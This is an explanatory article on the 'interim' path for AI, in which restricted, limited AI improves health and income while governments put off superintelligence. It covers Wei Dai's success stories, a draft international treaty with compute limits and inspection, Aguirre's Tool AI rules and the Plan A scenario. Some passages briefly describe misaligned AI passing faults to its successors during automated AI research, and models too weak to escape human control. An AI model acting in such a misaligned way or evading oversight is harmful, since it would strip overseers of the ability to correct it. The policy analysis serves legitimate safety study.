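# AI that raises living standards while humanity delays solving hard problems

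## Where the idea comes from and what it claims

The interim story is one account of how advanced artificial intelligence could turn out well. In this story, governments agree not to let AI exceed a level of capability that researchers judge safe. Within that limit, companies, hospitals and universities go on using AI to find drugs, cure diseases and raise output, so that people live longer and earn more. Meanwhile, researchers get time to work on the questions that need answers before anyone builds far more powerful AI. The interim period lasts from the start of the restraint until people decide either to build much more capable AI or never to build it.

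During this period, people use limited AI, which they keep below a chosen level of capability, generality or autonomy because they judge it safe there. They put off building AI beyond that level, up to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A central obstacle to building superintelligence safely is alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Limited AI can be safe without being well aligned, because it may be too weak to do much damage or a person may check everything it proposes before acting on it. Neither safeguard would offer much protection against a system smarter than the person checking it.

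AI is unlikely to stop at a convenient level by itself. Developers can often make it more capable by adding compute, the computing power used to train and run it. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that using ten times as much compute is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. That is one reason it doubts that AI will linger at the level of the best human scientists. An interim period would therefore exist only if people imposed one. The essay also predicts that weak AI will be subhuman at some tasks and superhuman at others, which makes a limit on capability hard to define. A system could outdo every chemist at predicting how a molecule behaves and still misread a simple diagram, so whoever sets the limit has to decide which abilities count.

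### Dai's version

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes on AI safety, named this idea the "Interim Quality-of-Life Improver" in 2019. He credited it to Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, though he could not find where Shah had written it down. The idea was one of several "success stories" Dai collected, meaning scenarios in which safety researchers' work would help bring about a good outcome. He collected them because he had noticed that researchers who described their goals in similar words did not always want the same thing.

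In Dai's version, world powers coordinate to limit AI, which gives safety researchers longer to work out how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work) that is both very safe and highly capable. Dai thought it may be a good idea to deploy "relatively safe, limited AIs" in the meantime to make people's lives better, for example by curing diseases and solving pressing scientific and technological problems. He did not require these systems to be the most capable or the most efficient of their time. He also did not specify where the limit should be set or how long the wait should last.

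Dai suggested that deploying limited AI may be politically advisable or morally correct, but he didn't argue for either claim. A political argument would be that citizens are more likely to accept a government's request to forgo powerful AI if they can see how the permitted AI helps them. A moral argument would be that delay harms people who are dying of diseases AI could help to cure, even if it benefits later generations. These arguments support slightly different policies, since the political one would justify as much useful AI as keeps the agreement popular, while the moral one calls for as much as safety allows.

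Dai compared this story with four others. In the Sovereign Singleton, an autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and optimizes it according to some specification of human values. In the Pivotal Tool, people use a powerful AI for one limited but decisive act, such as preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence, after which the AI stops and waits for instructions. In the Corrigible Contender, a semi-autonomous AGI acts on the short-term preferences of the people it serves and stays competitive with other AGIs, including unaligned ones. In the Research Assistant, a project with a lead over its competitors builds AI that helps with its research and so widens its lead.

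### How the interim story compares

Dai rated all five stories on seven points. The ratings are his own judgements, and he invited readers to dispute them.

| | Interim story | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | Low | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Low | Very high | Medium | High | Low |
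| Reliance on human safety | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Capability lead needed | None | High | High | None | Low |
| Tolerates a loss of capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Strong global coordination | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Controlled access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Dai used "autonomy" to mean operating without a human in the loop, that is, without a person who reviews what the system does. Limited AI rates low on autonomy because its work does not require more. When a system proposes a drug or a battery design, chemists, engineers and regulators can examine the proposal before anyone acts on it, and people still decide society's overall direction.

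The safety problems rate low in difficulty because nobody has to align a very capable system during the interim period. *AI safety tax dynamics*, an essay on how the cost of making AI safe changes as AI improves, lends this some support. It argues that keeping early AGI from threatening humanity's survival has a low cost, because systems about as smart as humans have few ways to pose such a threat. For instance, they would find it hard to amass enough independent power to become major actors. That argument covers only the very worst outcomes, and limited AI could still help someone commit fraud or break into a computer network. The low rating also applies only to the interim period. Dai's researchers are still aiming at a highly capable AGI, so whoever builds it will face safety problems like those he rated "high" or "very high" in other columns, though they will be better prepared if the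 interim period has gone well.

The term "reliance on human safety" puzzled some of Dai's readers. It means how much a good outcome depends on the people in control having sound judgement and values that hold up under pressure. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, disputed Dai's "high" rating for the Pivotal Tool. He imagined highly competent, safety-conscious developers using their AI to shut down unsafe projects, which would prevent most of the trouble. Another reader replied that an AI that takes orders tempts its users for as long as they have it, whereas an autonomous one tempts people mainly while they are building it. A further reply distinguished how much an outcome depends on human judgement from how likely that judgement is to fail, since careful developers make failure less likely but the outcome still depends on them.

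This row reflects a worry that Dai had described earlier. Machine-learning systems tend to give poor answers on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them entertainments they could not resist, or produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people's AI might also corrupt their values on purpose. Dai thought the attacker would have the advantage, because it is easy to measure whether a target has changed his mind and hard to tell manipulation from useful discussion. Shah found the analogy with machine learning weaker than it looks, since people can reason explicitly and ought to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Dai accepted that gut feeling and deliberate reasoning check each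 other to some extent, but pointed out that both can go wrong in the same direction.

Dai did not say why the interim story rates "medium" here. The reason is probably that people stay in charge throughout, as they do with the Pivotal Tool, but their AI is weaker, so they gain less power and face fewer choices they are unprepared for. There is a fair case for "high", because the people in charge have to maintain an agreement for the whole interim period and then judge correctly when to end it.

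Limited AI doesn't need to be more capable than other AI, because under the agreement it has no dangerous rivals. The Corrigible Contender doesn't need to be more capable either, but only because it can survive among rivals as an equal, so it has to keep up with them. This matters because safety measures often leave an AI less capable than an unaligned one that somebody else builds with comparable resources. In the interim story, that loss is acceptable. If a drug-discovery system has to wait for human approval at every stage, the drugs arrive later, but no competitor gains control over the future in the meantime.

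Of the five stories, this is the only one for which Dai assumed strong global coordination, meaning enough to prevent unaligned competitors from arising. The entries his column marks as easy depend on this assumption. The approach therefore avoids a hard engineering problem, at least for a while, but requires solving a hard political one. Without an agreement, there is a danger of capability racing, in which developers or states push AI forward because each fears that a rival will get there first. If one government broke the agreement and built something much stronger, limited AI would need a lead it didn't have, and every ability its makers had given up for safety would put them at a disadvantage.

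Controlled access means that only a small number of people can use the AI itself. Dai gave no reason for the "yes", but one plausible reason is that each additional user might remove the limits or use the system to develop a stronger successor. Restricting access is in tension with the aim of improving life for everyone, because most people would have to receive the benefits through products, such as a medicine or cheaper energy, and would seldom use the AI directly. Giving the public direct access would require limits that hold up when millions of people, some of them hostile, test them.

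### Whether the agreement is essential

When Dai asked where the idea came from, Shah suggested two of his own essays, in which people stay in charge and use AI that follows human norms as a tool for faster progress. He thought he had believed something like the interim story in early or mid 2018. He said the essays were similar to Dai's version but not identical. Dai replied that the main difference seemed to be coordination, which Shah had not explicitly mentioned, and asked whether he had it in mind.

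Shah called it "a free variable". He could imagine a world that did not need very strong coordination, because AI that improves the quality of life might be just as competitive as any other kind. He could also imagine one where powerful unaligned AI was very easy to build, so governments would have to coordinate to prevent it. He suspected that he and Dai differed mostly in emphasis.

If nobody enforces a limit, useful AI has to keep up with whatever else people are building. It can then no longer tolerate much loss of capability, so that entry in Dai's table changes from "yes" to "no". The story starts to resemble the Corrigible Contender, whose safety problems Dai rated "high". Shah's version without an agreement works only if making AI safe takes away little of its capability.

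In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019) reported that Shah put the chance of AI systems being safe without additional intervention at about 90%. His optimism rested largely on his expectations that AI would develop fairly gradually and that researchers would correct safety problems as they arose. The figure is one researcher's estimate and is only as reliable as those two expectations. People who share them will see a worldwide agreement as an extra precaution, while people who expect sudden jumps in capability, or problems that stay hidden until it is too late to fix them, will see it as essential.

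### Limits on development and limits on deployment

Dai wrote that world powers might limit the "development or deployment" of AI capabilities, without choosing between the two. A limit on development forbids anyone to build a system above a certain level, while a limit on deployment lets developers build one but not release or use it. A patient who receives a new drug may notice no difference, because the AI in general use is limited in both cases, but the danger is different because the powerful systems exist under a limit on deployment.

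A contributor to the discussion *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?* described how things could go wrong when a developer uses AI to automate its own AI research. If that AI is misaligned, it may pass the fault on to its successors, and the process could end in a misaligned superintelligence before anything has left the data centre. On this view, people should intervene while they are still deciding what to build and what work to give it inside the company, because a rule that covers only public release would come too late.

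The same discussion includes a caution against limiting AI use inside a company too broadly. Existing models can make a data centre more secure, for example by flagging unusual activity, and this does no harm so long as they do not replace human staff and nobody relies on them to catch everything. A sensible limit would have to distinguish this kind of work from work that produces stronger AI.

A limit on development avoids the problem of dangerous systems existing out of public view, but it also prevents safety researchers from running experiments on those systems. They have to study weaker ones and hope that the lessons carry over. Dai's interim period is meant to give those researchers time, so the choice between the two limits affects what they can do with it.

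### The hard problems

The hard problems that the interim story puts off are how to make very capable AI safe, what humanity values, and what to do with the long-term future. Dai's 2019 list of open questions, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, includes an example of each. On safety, he asked what correct philosophical reasoning consists of and how designers could specify it in an AI. On values, he asked whether it would be fair to share the benefits of AGI equally among everyone now alive, or according to how much AI service each person can afford, and what claim people at other times might have. On the long-term future, he asked whether people should care less about what happens far away in time or space.

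Doctors can cure a disease without settling any of these questions, which is why humanity can put them off in the story. But the question of fair shares can't be put off entirely. As soon as limited AI produces something valuable, somebody has to decide who gets it, so a rough answer will be in force long before a considered one is ready.

It is also unclear whether more time would help. One reader of Dai's list thought several of its questions were already closed, because no ethical theory could be rigorous enough to count as the correct one, and that further work on them would only frustrate the people doing it. If so, a long wait would allow progress on the engineering but little else. Dai instead asked whether people relying on their own philosophical abilities would be likely to make good decisions about what to do with the benefits of AGI. Shah thought the interim story resembled the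 Long Reflection, a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill that humanity take a long time to work out what is of value before it acts irreversibly.

Whether the interim story could work depends on how much limited AI can do for people's health and incomes, whether rival governments and companies would hold back from building more capable AI, how long the interim period could last, and whether people would use the time to solve the hard problems.

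## A worldwide limit, with useful AI permitted below it

In the strictest version of the interim story, governments first stop AI from becoming more capable, and people keep using the AI that already seems safe. The case for stopping early is that governments can raise the limit later, though people lose some benefits in the meantime. If governments stop too late, somebody may already have built a system that nobody can control, and there may be no second attempt. Researchers can't yet say in advance at what point a system becomes dangerous, so the cautious course is to stop well short of where that point might be.

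In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a draft treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence. Readers can accept the argument without sharing the institute's pessimism, because even a 10% chance of human extinction, they write, is far more risk than governments tolerate in fields such as nuclear power. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that it would deprive the world of some beneficial AI, require the United States to give up its lead, and impose losses on industry and financial markets.

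### What governments would forbid

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would work out the detailed rules. The main rules limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used in training, the computation that produces a model.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
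|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval needed from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |

Sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI) cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ in under three hours.

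In the middle band, developers would have to give the technical body access to their code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. Inspectors from either government could refuse permission. The technical body could also pause a run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

The ban would start below the training compute of models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure because they wanted a margin and because developers get more capability out of the same compute every year. They would have preferred a ceiling on capability, but they limited compute because developers can estimate it before training a model, while nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

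Governments would also restrict research into much more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, into training methods that spread the work over scattered chips, and into better AI chips. Without these restrictions, better algorithms would gradually make dangerous training possible on clusters too small to find. Scher and colleagues are uneasy about this part of their plan and call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

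### What would stay legal

The treaty would let people keep using the AI they have. Companies could run existing models on monitored chips, so a service like ChatGPT could continue with the versions it had when the agreement took effect. Anyone could train a small model without permission. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the chips, and owners would keep the chips they had.

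Under the draft, research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged", including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for particular tasks. For uses the technical body judges safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, it could presume approval for training in the middle band, or even allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

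These exceptions are the part of the treaty closest to Wei Dai's story of safe, limited AI that cures diseases, but their wording is vague. The treaty allows application-specific research only if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities", and the technical body would have to decide case by case what that means. A model that reasons well about biology may reason better about other things too. Either leading government could veto an exception, and might be tempted to when a rival's companies stood to gain.

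The main loss would be the next generation of general-purpose models. A hospital could keep its current AI assistant for years but could not replace it with a much more capable one.

### How each side would check on the other

Much of the draft deals with verification, or how each party checks that the others keep the agreement, because the two leading governments do not trust each other. Within 120 days, every party would have to find each cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, move it into a declared facility and enter it in a register. Parties would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

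Satellite images and electricity demand reveal sites with 10,000 or more of these chips. To find smaller clusters, investigators would have to rely on information from sales records, interviews, informers and the black market. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic because, under the schedule in the plan's own appendix, governments would register clusters of 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

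Inspectors would then have to check that the declared chips were running old models and not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so chips on slow connections could serve users but not train a large model. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

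Any party could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the draft lets the council order an inspection only by consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not prove a violation. Each government would still have its own spies and satellites, and the treaty would promise asylum to whistleblowers.

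Enforcement begins with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a party could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, and the other parties agree not to retaliate. This also applies to countries outside the treaty. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters or permanently disable them. A small country would have good reason to take these threats seriously, but it is much less clear that they would restrain the United States or China.

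### Why stop now, and for how long

Scher and colleagues argue that a limit is easier to enforce if it starts before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, banning new training is not enough, because people could do harm just by running it. Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI, which is harder and more intrusive than looking for large training runs. An AI that could do AI research would be a particular problem, because it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Delay also allows chips to spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

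A weakness of this reasoning is that it favours stopping at almost any date. People were also uncertain about the danger point in 2020, and a halt then would have ruled out most of what AI now does for its users. The argument is stronger today because developers are closer to automating AI research, after which a treaty that relies only on monitoring training would stop working. Waiting for clearer evidence might delay a halt until that point.

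The draft sets no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they take on and once experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They think a five-year pause would reduce the risk substantially but might be too short, and they want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades.

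*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for no superintelligence for at least twenty years. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, ControlAI's director said that a definite figure forces planners to check whether their measures would hold for that long. He chose twenty years because governments are slow to build institutions and scientists would need time to develop a way of measuring intelligence. The figure is therefore a planning target, not an estimate of how long alignment will take. Other AI development would continue, and he expected it to transform work and education even without superintelligence.

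### Limiting the type of system

A count of operations says little about what a model is for. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, put more weight on the kind of system. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He argued that the gravest danger comes from combining three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight.
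- **Generality:** it can do many kinds of work, including work that nobody specifically trained it to do.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

Developers could build systems that lacked at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A very knowledgeable system that only answers questions can be general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI". He compares their danger to that of a chainsaw, which is easier to manage than that of a pet tiger.

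Aguirre's rules become stricter as a system acquires more of the three properties. A system strong in one would need no approval before training, though regulators might ask for evidence of safety before people used it. A system strong in two would need registration and an independent audit. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need approval before training and would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below a set level. The developer would also be liable for any harm the system did, even without negligence. Aguirre expects these terms to deter most companies from building such systems.

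Aguirre would back these rules with two absolute limits, which governments could change by international agreement. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system, or run one faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would have forbidden new models as large as some already in use. No existing system had reached Aguirre's cap when he proposed it in March 2025, so it left developers some room to advance.

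He also endorsed *A Narrow Path*, which would channel all the most advanced AI development through a single international body. He thought this proposal would take even more political will than his own plan.

### One drug-discovery system, three kinds of limit

Suppose a company wants to build a model that proposes molecules to block a particular protein and predicts which of them would be toxic. Chemists would then choose the most promising molecules, make them and test them.

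If governments limit compute, the company can probably go ahead without telling anyone. Aguirre says that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Since no model had then reached 10²⁷ FLOP, AlphaFold must have taken less than 10²², the level at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins. A much larger model would need both governments' approval, unless the exception for medical technology applied. But a model of AlphaFold's size designed to invent nerve agents would also escape notice.

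If the limit depends on the type of system, Aguirre's rules would let the company train its model freely, because the model is expert at one task but is narrow and takes no action. The company might still have to show that the model was safe before selling it. But Aguirre makes an exception for especially risky subjects. An AI expert in virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, and so might a model expert in poisons. Regulators would therefore have to consider the model's subject as well as how it works.

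Under a limit on tested capability, evaluators would check what the finished model can do, for instance whether it can design a chemical weapon. Of the three limits, this one comes closest to measuring what people want to know. But evaluators can test the finished model only after somebody has built it, and by then a thief could copy it. Tests can also miss abilities that users later bring out with better instructions. The draft treaty includes tests mainly so that the technical body can check whether its compute limits are still low enough.

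The three approaches differ more sharply if the company then connects its model to a general-purpose AI agent that reads the scientific literature, plans experiments and runs a robotic laboratory overnight. The draft treaty would probably allow this, as long as the agent uses a model that predates the agreement and needs little further training. Under Aguirre's rules, the agent may have all three dangerous properties, so the company would need to get advance approval or give chemists control over each important step. Under a capability limit, nobody would know whether the agent was allowed until the tests were finished.

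### Where the line would fall in late 2026

The draft treaty would leave earlier models in use, so the AI available in the interim would depend on when the treaty took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty signed then would have frozen AI at roughly the level of that year's best models. One signed in December 2026 would leave people with agents that often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

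That would make verification harder. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so controlling training was enough. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so inspectors would probably also have to monitor how people used old models. The abstract of Scher and colleagues' plan, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, still described the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

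Aguirre's line has a different problem, which is that the leading agents of late 2026 plausibly combine all three properties as he defines them. He had set the line beyond the capabilities of early 2025 systems. To apply his rules now, governments would have to withdraw products that people already use, or restrict how long those products can work unsupervised. That is politically harder than banning something nobody depends on yet. *AI 2040: Plan A* avoids a fixed line by letting capability rise slowly under joint supervision.

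Judging whether it would be safe to stop at the 2026 level of AI depends partly on evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that claim in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

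This supports the premise that weak AI can be fairly safe without being well aligned. It is also a reason to stop soon. If the risk is low because capability is limited, each advance removes some of the protection, and developers have not shown that their safeguards could replace it.

The review does not establish where a safe limit would be. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its judgement concerned one company's models at one date, so it doesn't cover other developers, or twenty years in which users learn to get more out of old systems. It also concerned only misalignment. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic treats automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons as separate threats. A model too weak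 to escape human control might still help someone make a weapon, especially if it is good at chemistry.

### Whether tools would be enough

Aguirre thinks humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by forgoing AGI. Some of the most capable AI is already narrow, and the world has millions of scientists who could do more with better tools. He quotes an informed guess by Michael Webb, an economist formerly at the AI company DeepMind, that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

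Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, supports capability restraint, meaning deliberate efforts to slow or stop the growth of AI capability. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he agrees that narrower or less independent systems could in principle provide many of the same benefits, but he doubts that tools would supply as much as Aguirre hopes and expects the trade-offs to "bite harder". He warns advocates of restraint against playing down what people would give up.

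Carlsmith offers his doubt as a guess, without a detailed argument, but two of Aguirre's footnotes give it some support. In one, Aguirre observes that driving looks like a narrow task, but doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. In the other, he admits that trying hard to increase one of the three properties tends to increase the others. Medicine may well be similar. Predicting how a molecule binds to a protein is a narrow problem, but deciding which protein matters in a disease, or why a trial failed, takes much broader understanding. The most useful medical tools might therefore end up with the combination of properties that Aguirre wants to avoid.

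Aguirre anticipated part of this objection in the chapter *Engineering the future*. He accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but argues that medical advances would be worth little if AI led to a world war or the collapse of society. He adds that if AGI offers some great benefit that tools can't provide, people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" will get to enjoy the results.

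That last claim holds better for the young than for people who are old or ill. By Carlsmith's figure, about 60 million people die each year, which would come to 1.2 billion over a twenty-year hold, and more powerful AI might have saved some of them. Aguirre's reply also defends waiting, and that defence could be right even if tools turned out disappointing. Governments would then have to ask people to accept the limit mainly for safety, and could promise them less in return.

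## A slow, jointly supervised rise in capability

Governments could defend a limit on AI more easily if the permitted systems kept getting better. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China let AI improve for several years under joint supervision, then halt its progress at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040. By then AI does most of the work, and the average person has become about 200 times richer in a decade.

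The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. It calls the new scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors think superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 without government action. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

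Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, said in an interview that he and his co-authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5–20% (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Even if they did, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, above the 10% that Scher and colleagues thought no government should tolerate. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

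The scenario gives the United States unusually wise leaders, while other governments pursue their own interests. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Richard Ngo, who had criticised drafts of the scenario, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. It is also hard to tell whether the economic figures are goals or realistic estimates, since they describe a world in which governments make few serious mistakes.

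### From a deal to a moving ceiling

In the scenario, an American president proposes a deal to China in the late 2020s, when AI companies are close to automating their own research. China, which is losing the race, agrees. Companies everywhere stop training more capable models while the two governments set up ways to check on each other, which takes until 2030.

The arrangement has to work even if one government tries to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explained the scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments begin with new chips, which they can control because few companies design them and few factories make them. They order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors to check that they comply.

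Next, the governments look for chips already in use, much as they would under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The authors estimate that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, but a government might use the rest for a covert project. Owners then move their declared chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which auditors from the other country can inspect.

Monitoring equipment in these data centres would let both governments see what the chips are doing, but nobody has finished developing it. Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at under $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. It is harder to know whether the equipment would work against a government determined to fool it.

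Companies then start training again. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek go on developing and selling models, but they must stay below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and the same rate. People in every country can use the results. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing, so there is no world regulator. Kokotajlo compared this arrangement with the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War, when the two countries worked together and spied on each other.

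Companies must also publish how they train their models. Customers' conversations stay private, and so do the finished models, because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards. The authors hope that publication will make companies less keen to search for better algorithms, since rivals could copy any discovery. They would rather have AI improve through added compute, which inspectors can count. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

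This approach requires an enormous amount of compute. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculated from Plan A's figures that the world's stock of compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. To stop either country from exploiting this compute if the deal fails, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could quickly destroy them. The chips would also need the rival's regular permission to keep running.

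In the mid-2030s the governments halt the rise at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or even billions of AIs then work at that level, many of them on alignment, which they solve by about 2040 in the scenario. Governments give the aligned AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

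The "2040" in the title is a guess about how long alignment research will take, and partly a convenience for the story. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the halt can continue indefinitely, and Alexander would accept a wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed it.

### What people would gain

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of tradable permits for compute. By comparison, an economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

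A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or an average of 70% a year. The population barely increases and governments share out some of the proceeds, so the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold.

Most people stop working in the scenario. In 2027, 62% of adults have jobs, but by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans do. According to a report published on Webull, a share-trading platform, 60 million AI agents are running continuously at 20 times human speed by 2033, doing as much thinking as 1.2 billion people who never sleep.

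To replace their wages, the American government pays every adult a "citizen's dividend", using fees that companies pay for permits to run compute and robots. Published accounts give different amounts:

| Year | Astral Codex Ten | Webull |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | – | $45,000 |
| 2033 | $25,000 | – |
| 2035 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| 2040 | – | $10 million |

In Alexander's version, the dividend rises 64-fold between 2033 and 2035, although the cap on growth would let output rise only fourfold. The government pegs the dividend to compute, which becomes far more plentiful, and the dollar amounts account for steep falls in the price of most other goods. The figures may therefore be a poor guide to how much housing or medical care a person could buy.

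Kokotajlo described the gains more concretely. Robots build new apartment buildings, so everyone who wants a good home can have one, and AI and robots make most goods cheaply. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035. Kokotajlo is less sure how the changes would affect society, but he expects new ideologies, some devised by AI, to replace existing political factions as they break up. People would adapt more slowly than the technology changed because they would think no faster than before.

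Kokotajlo also thinks that people would gain a good deal even if AI stayed at its 2026 level, because over 20 years they would learn to use it in ways that changed the world as much as the internet did. Plan A should therefore get credit only for the gains beyond these, and governments have to weigh those extra gains against the risk of building much more capable AI.

### The assumptions behind the figures

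The projections assume that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including physical work. They also assume that investors keep paying for data centres until AI earns enough to justify the cost, that power stations and chip factories can expand very quickly, and that robots become good enough to build much of this infrastructure.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would happen if investment collapsed, electricity ran short or robots lagged behind. Kokotajlo replied that shortages would slow growth, but not enough to prevent the rates in the scenario. He also argued that companies close to automating AI research are probably close to having robots that can build factories.

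Another commenter, with long experience in industrial environments, disagreed. He wrote that even folding sheet metal is very difficult to automate, and that permits and raw materials take time however clever the designers are. He expected a robotics company founded in 2026 to reach maturity in about 2040. AI could design a power station in an afternoon, but builders would still have to pour the concrete and connect the station to the grid. These delays are a good reason to doubt the dates, but less clearly a reason to doubt that growth would be fast by historical standards. Even if the estimate of output growth were ten times too high, people would still end up about 20 times richer.

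Mowshowitz called the projections "overly optimistic, but not crazy" and thought the plan would survive much slower growth. Its safety measures probably would, since they don't depend on people becoming rich. The political bargain is less likely to survive, because people who lose their jobs before the dividend becomes generous may not support it for long. Mowshowitz also quoted Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful.

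The figures also depend on the government continuing to pay. One commenter asked whether it might decide to spend the money on something else. When only 8% of people work, the rest can't pressure the government by striking, though they can still vote. Alexander's account relies on trustworthy AI forecasters to persuade voters and politicians to adopt good policies. That would help with disagreements about a policy's effects, but not with a government that understood those effects and preferred to keep the money.

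### Keeping growth from becoming dangerous

Growth this fast could start an arms race of its own. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would be nine times larger relative to China's after ten years than at the start. The United States could then easily defeat China without breaking any rule about AI. The technology that cures cancer might also help someone make a biological weapon.

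In the scenario, governments respond by confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor. An advanced factory would be built inside a zone, where foreign inspectors could see what it made. The limit of one doubling a year also restricts how far one country can pull ahead of another.

This should work better for factories than for knowledge. Inspectors can count robots and examine shipments, but an employee could memorize the design of a dangerous virus and take it out of the zone. The plan therefore still needs AI that refuses to help with such designs.

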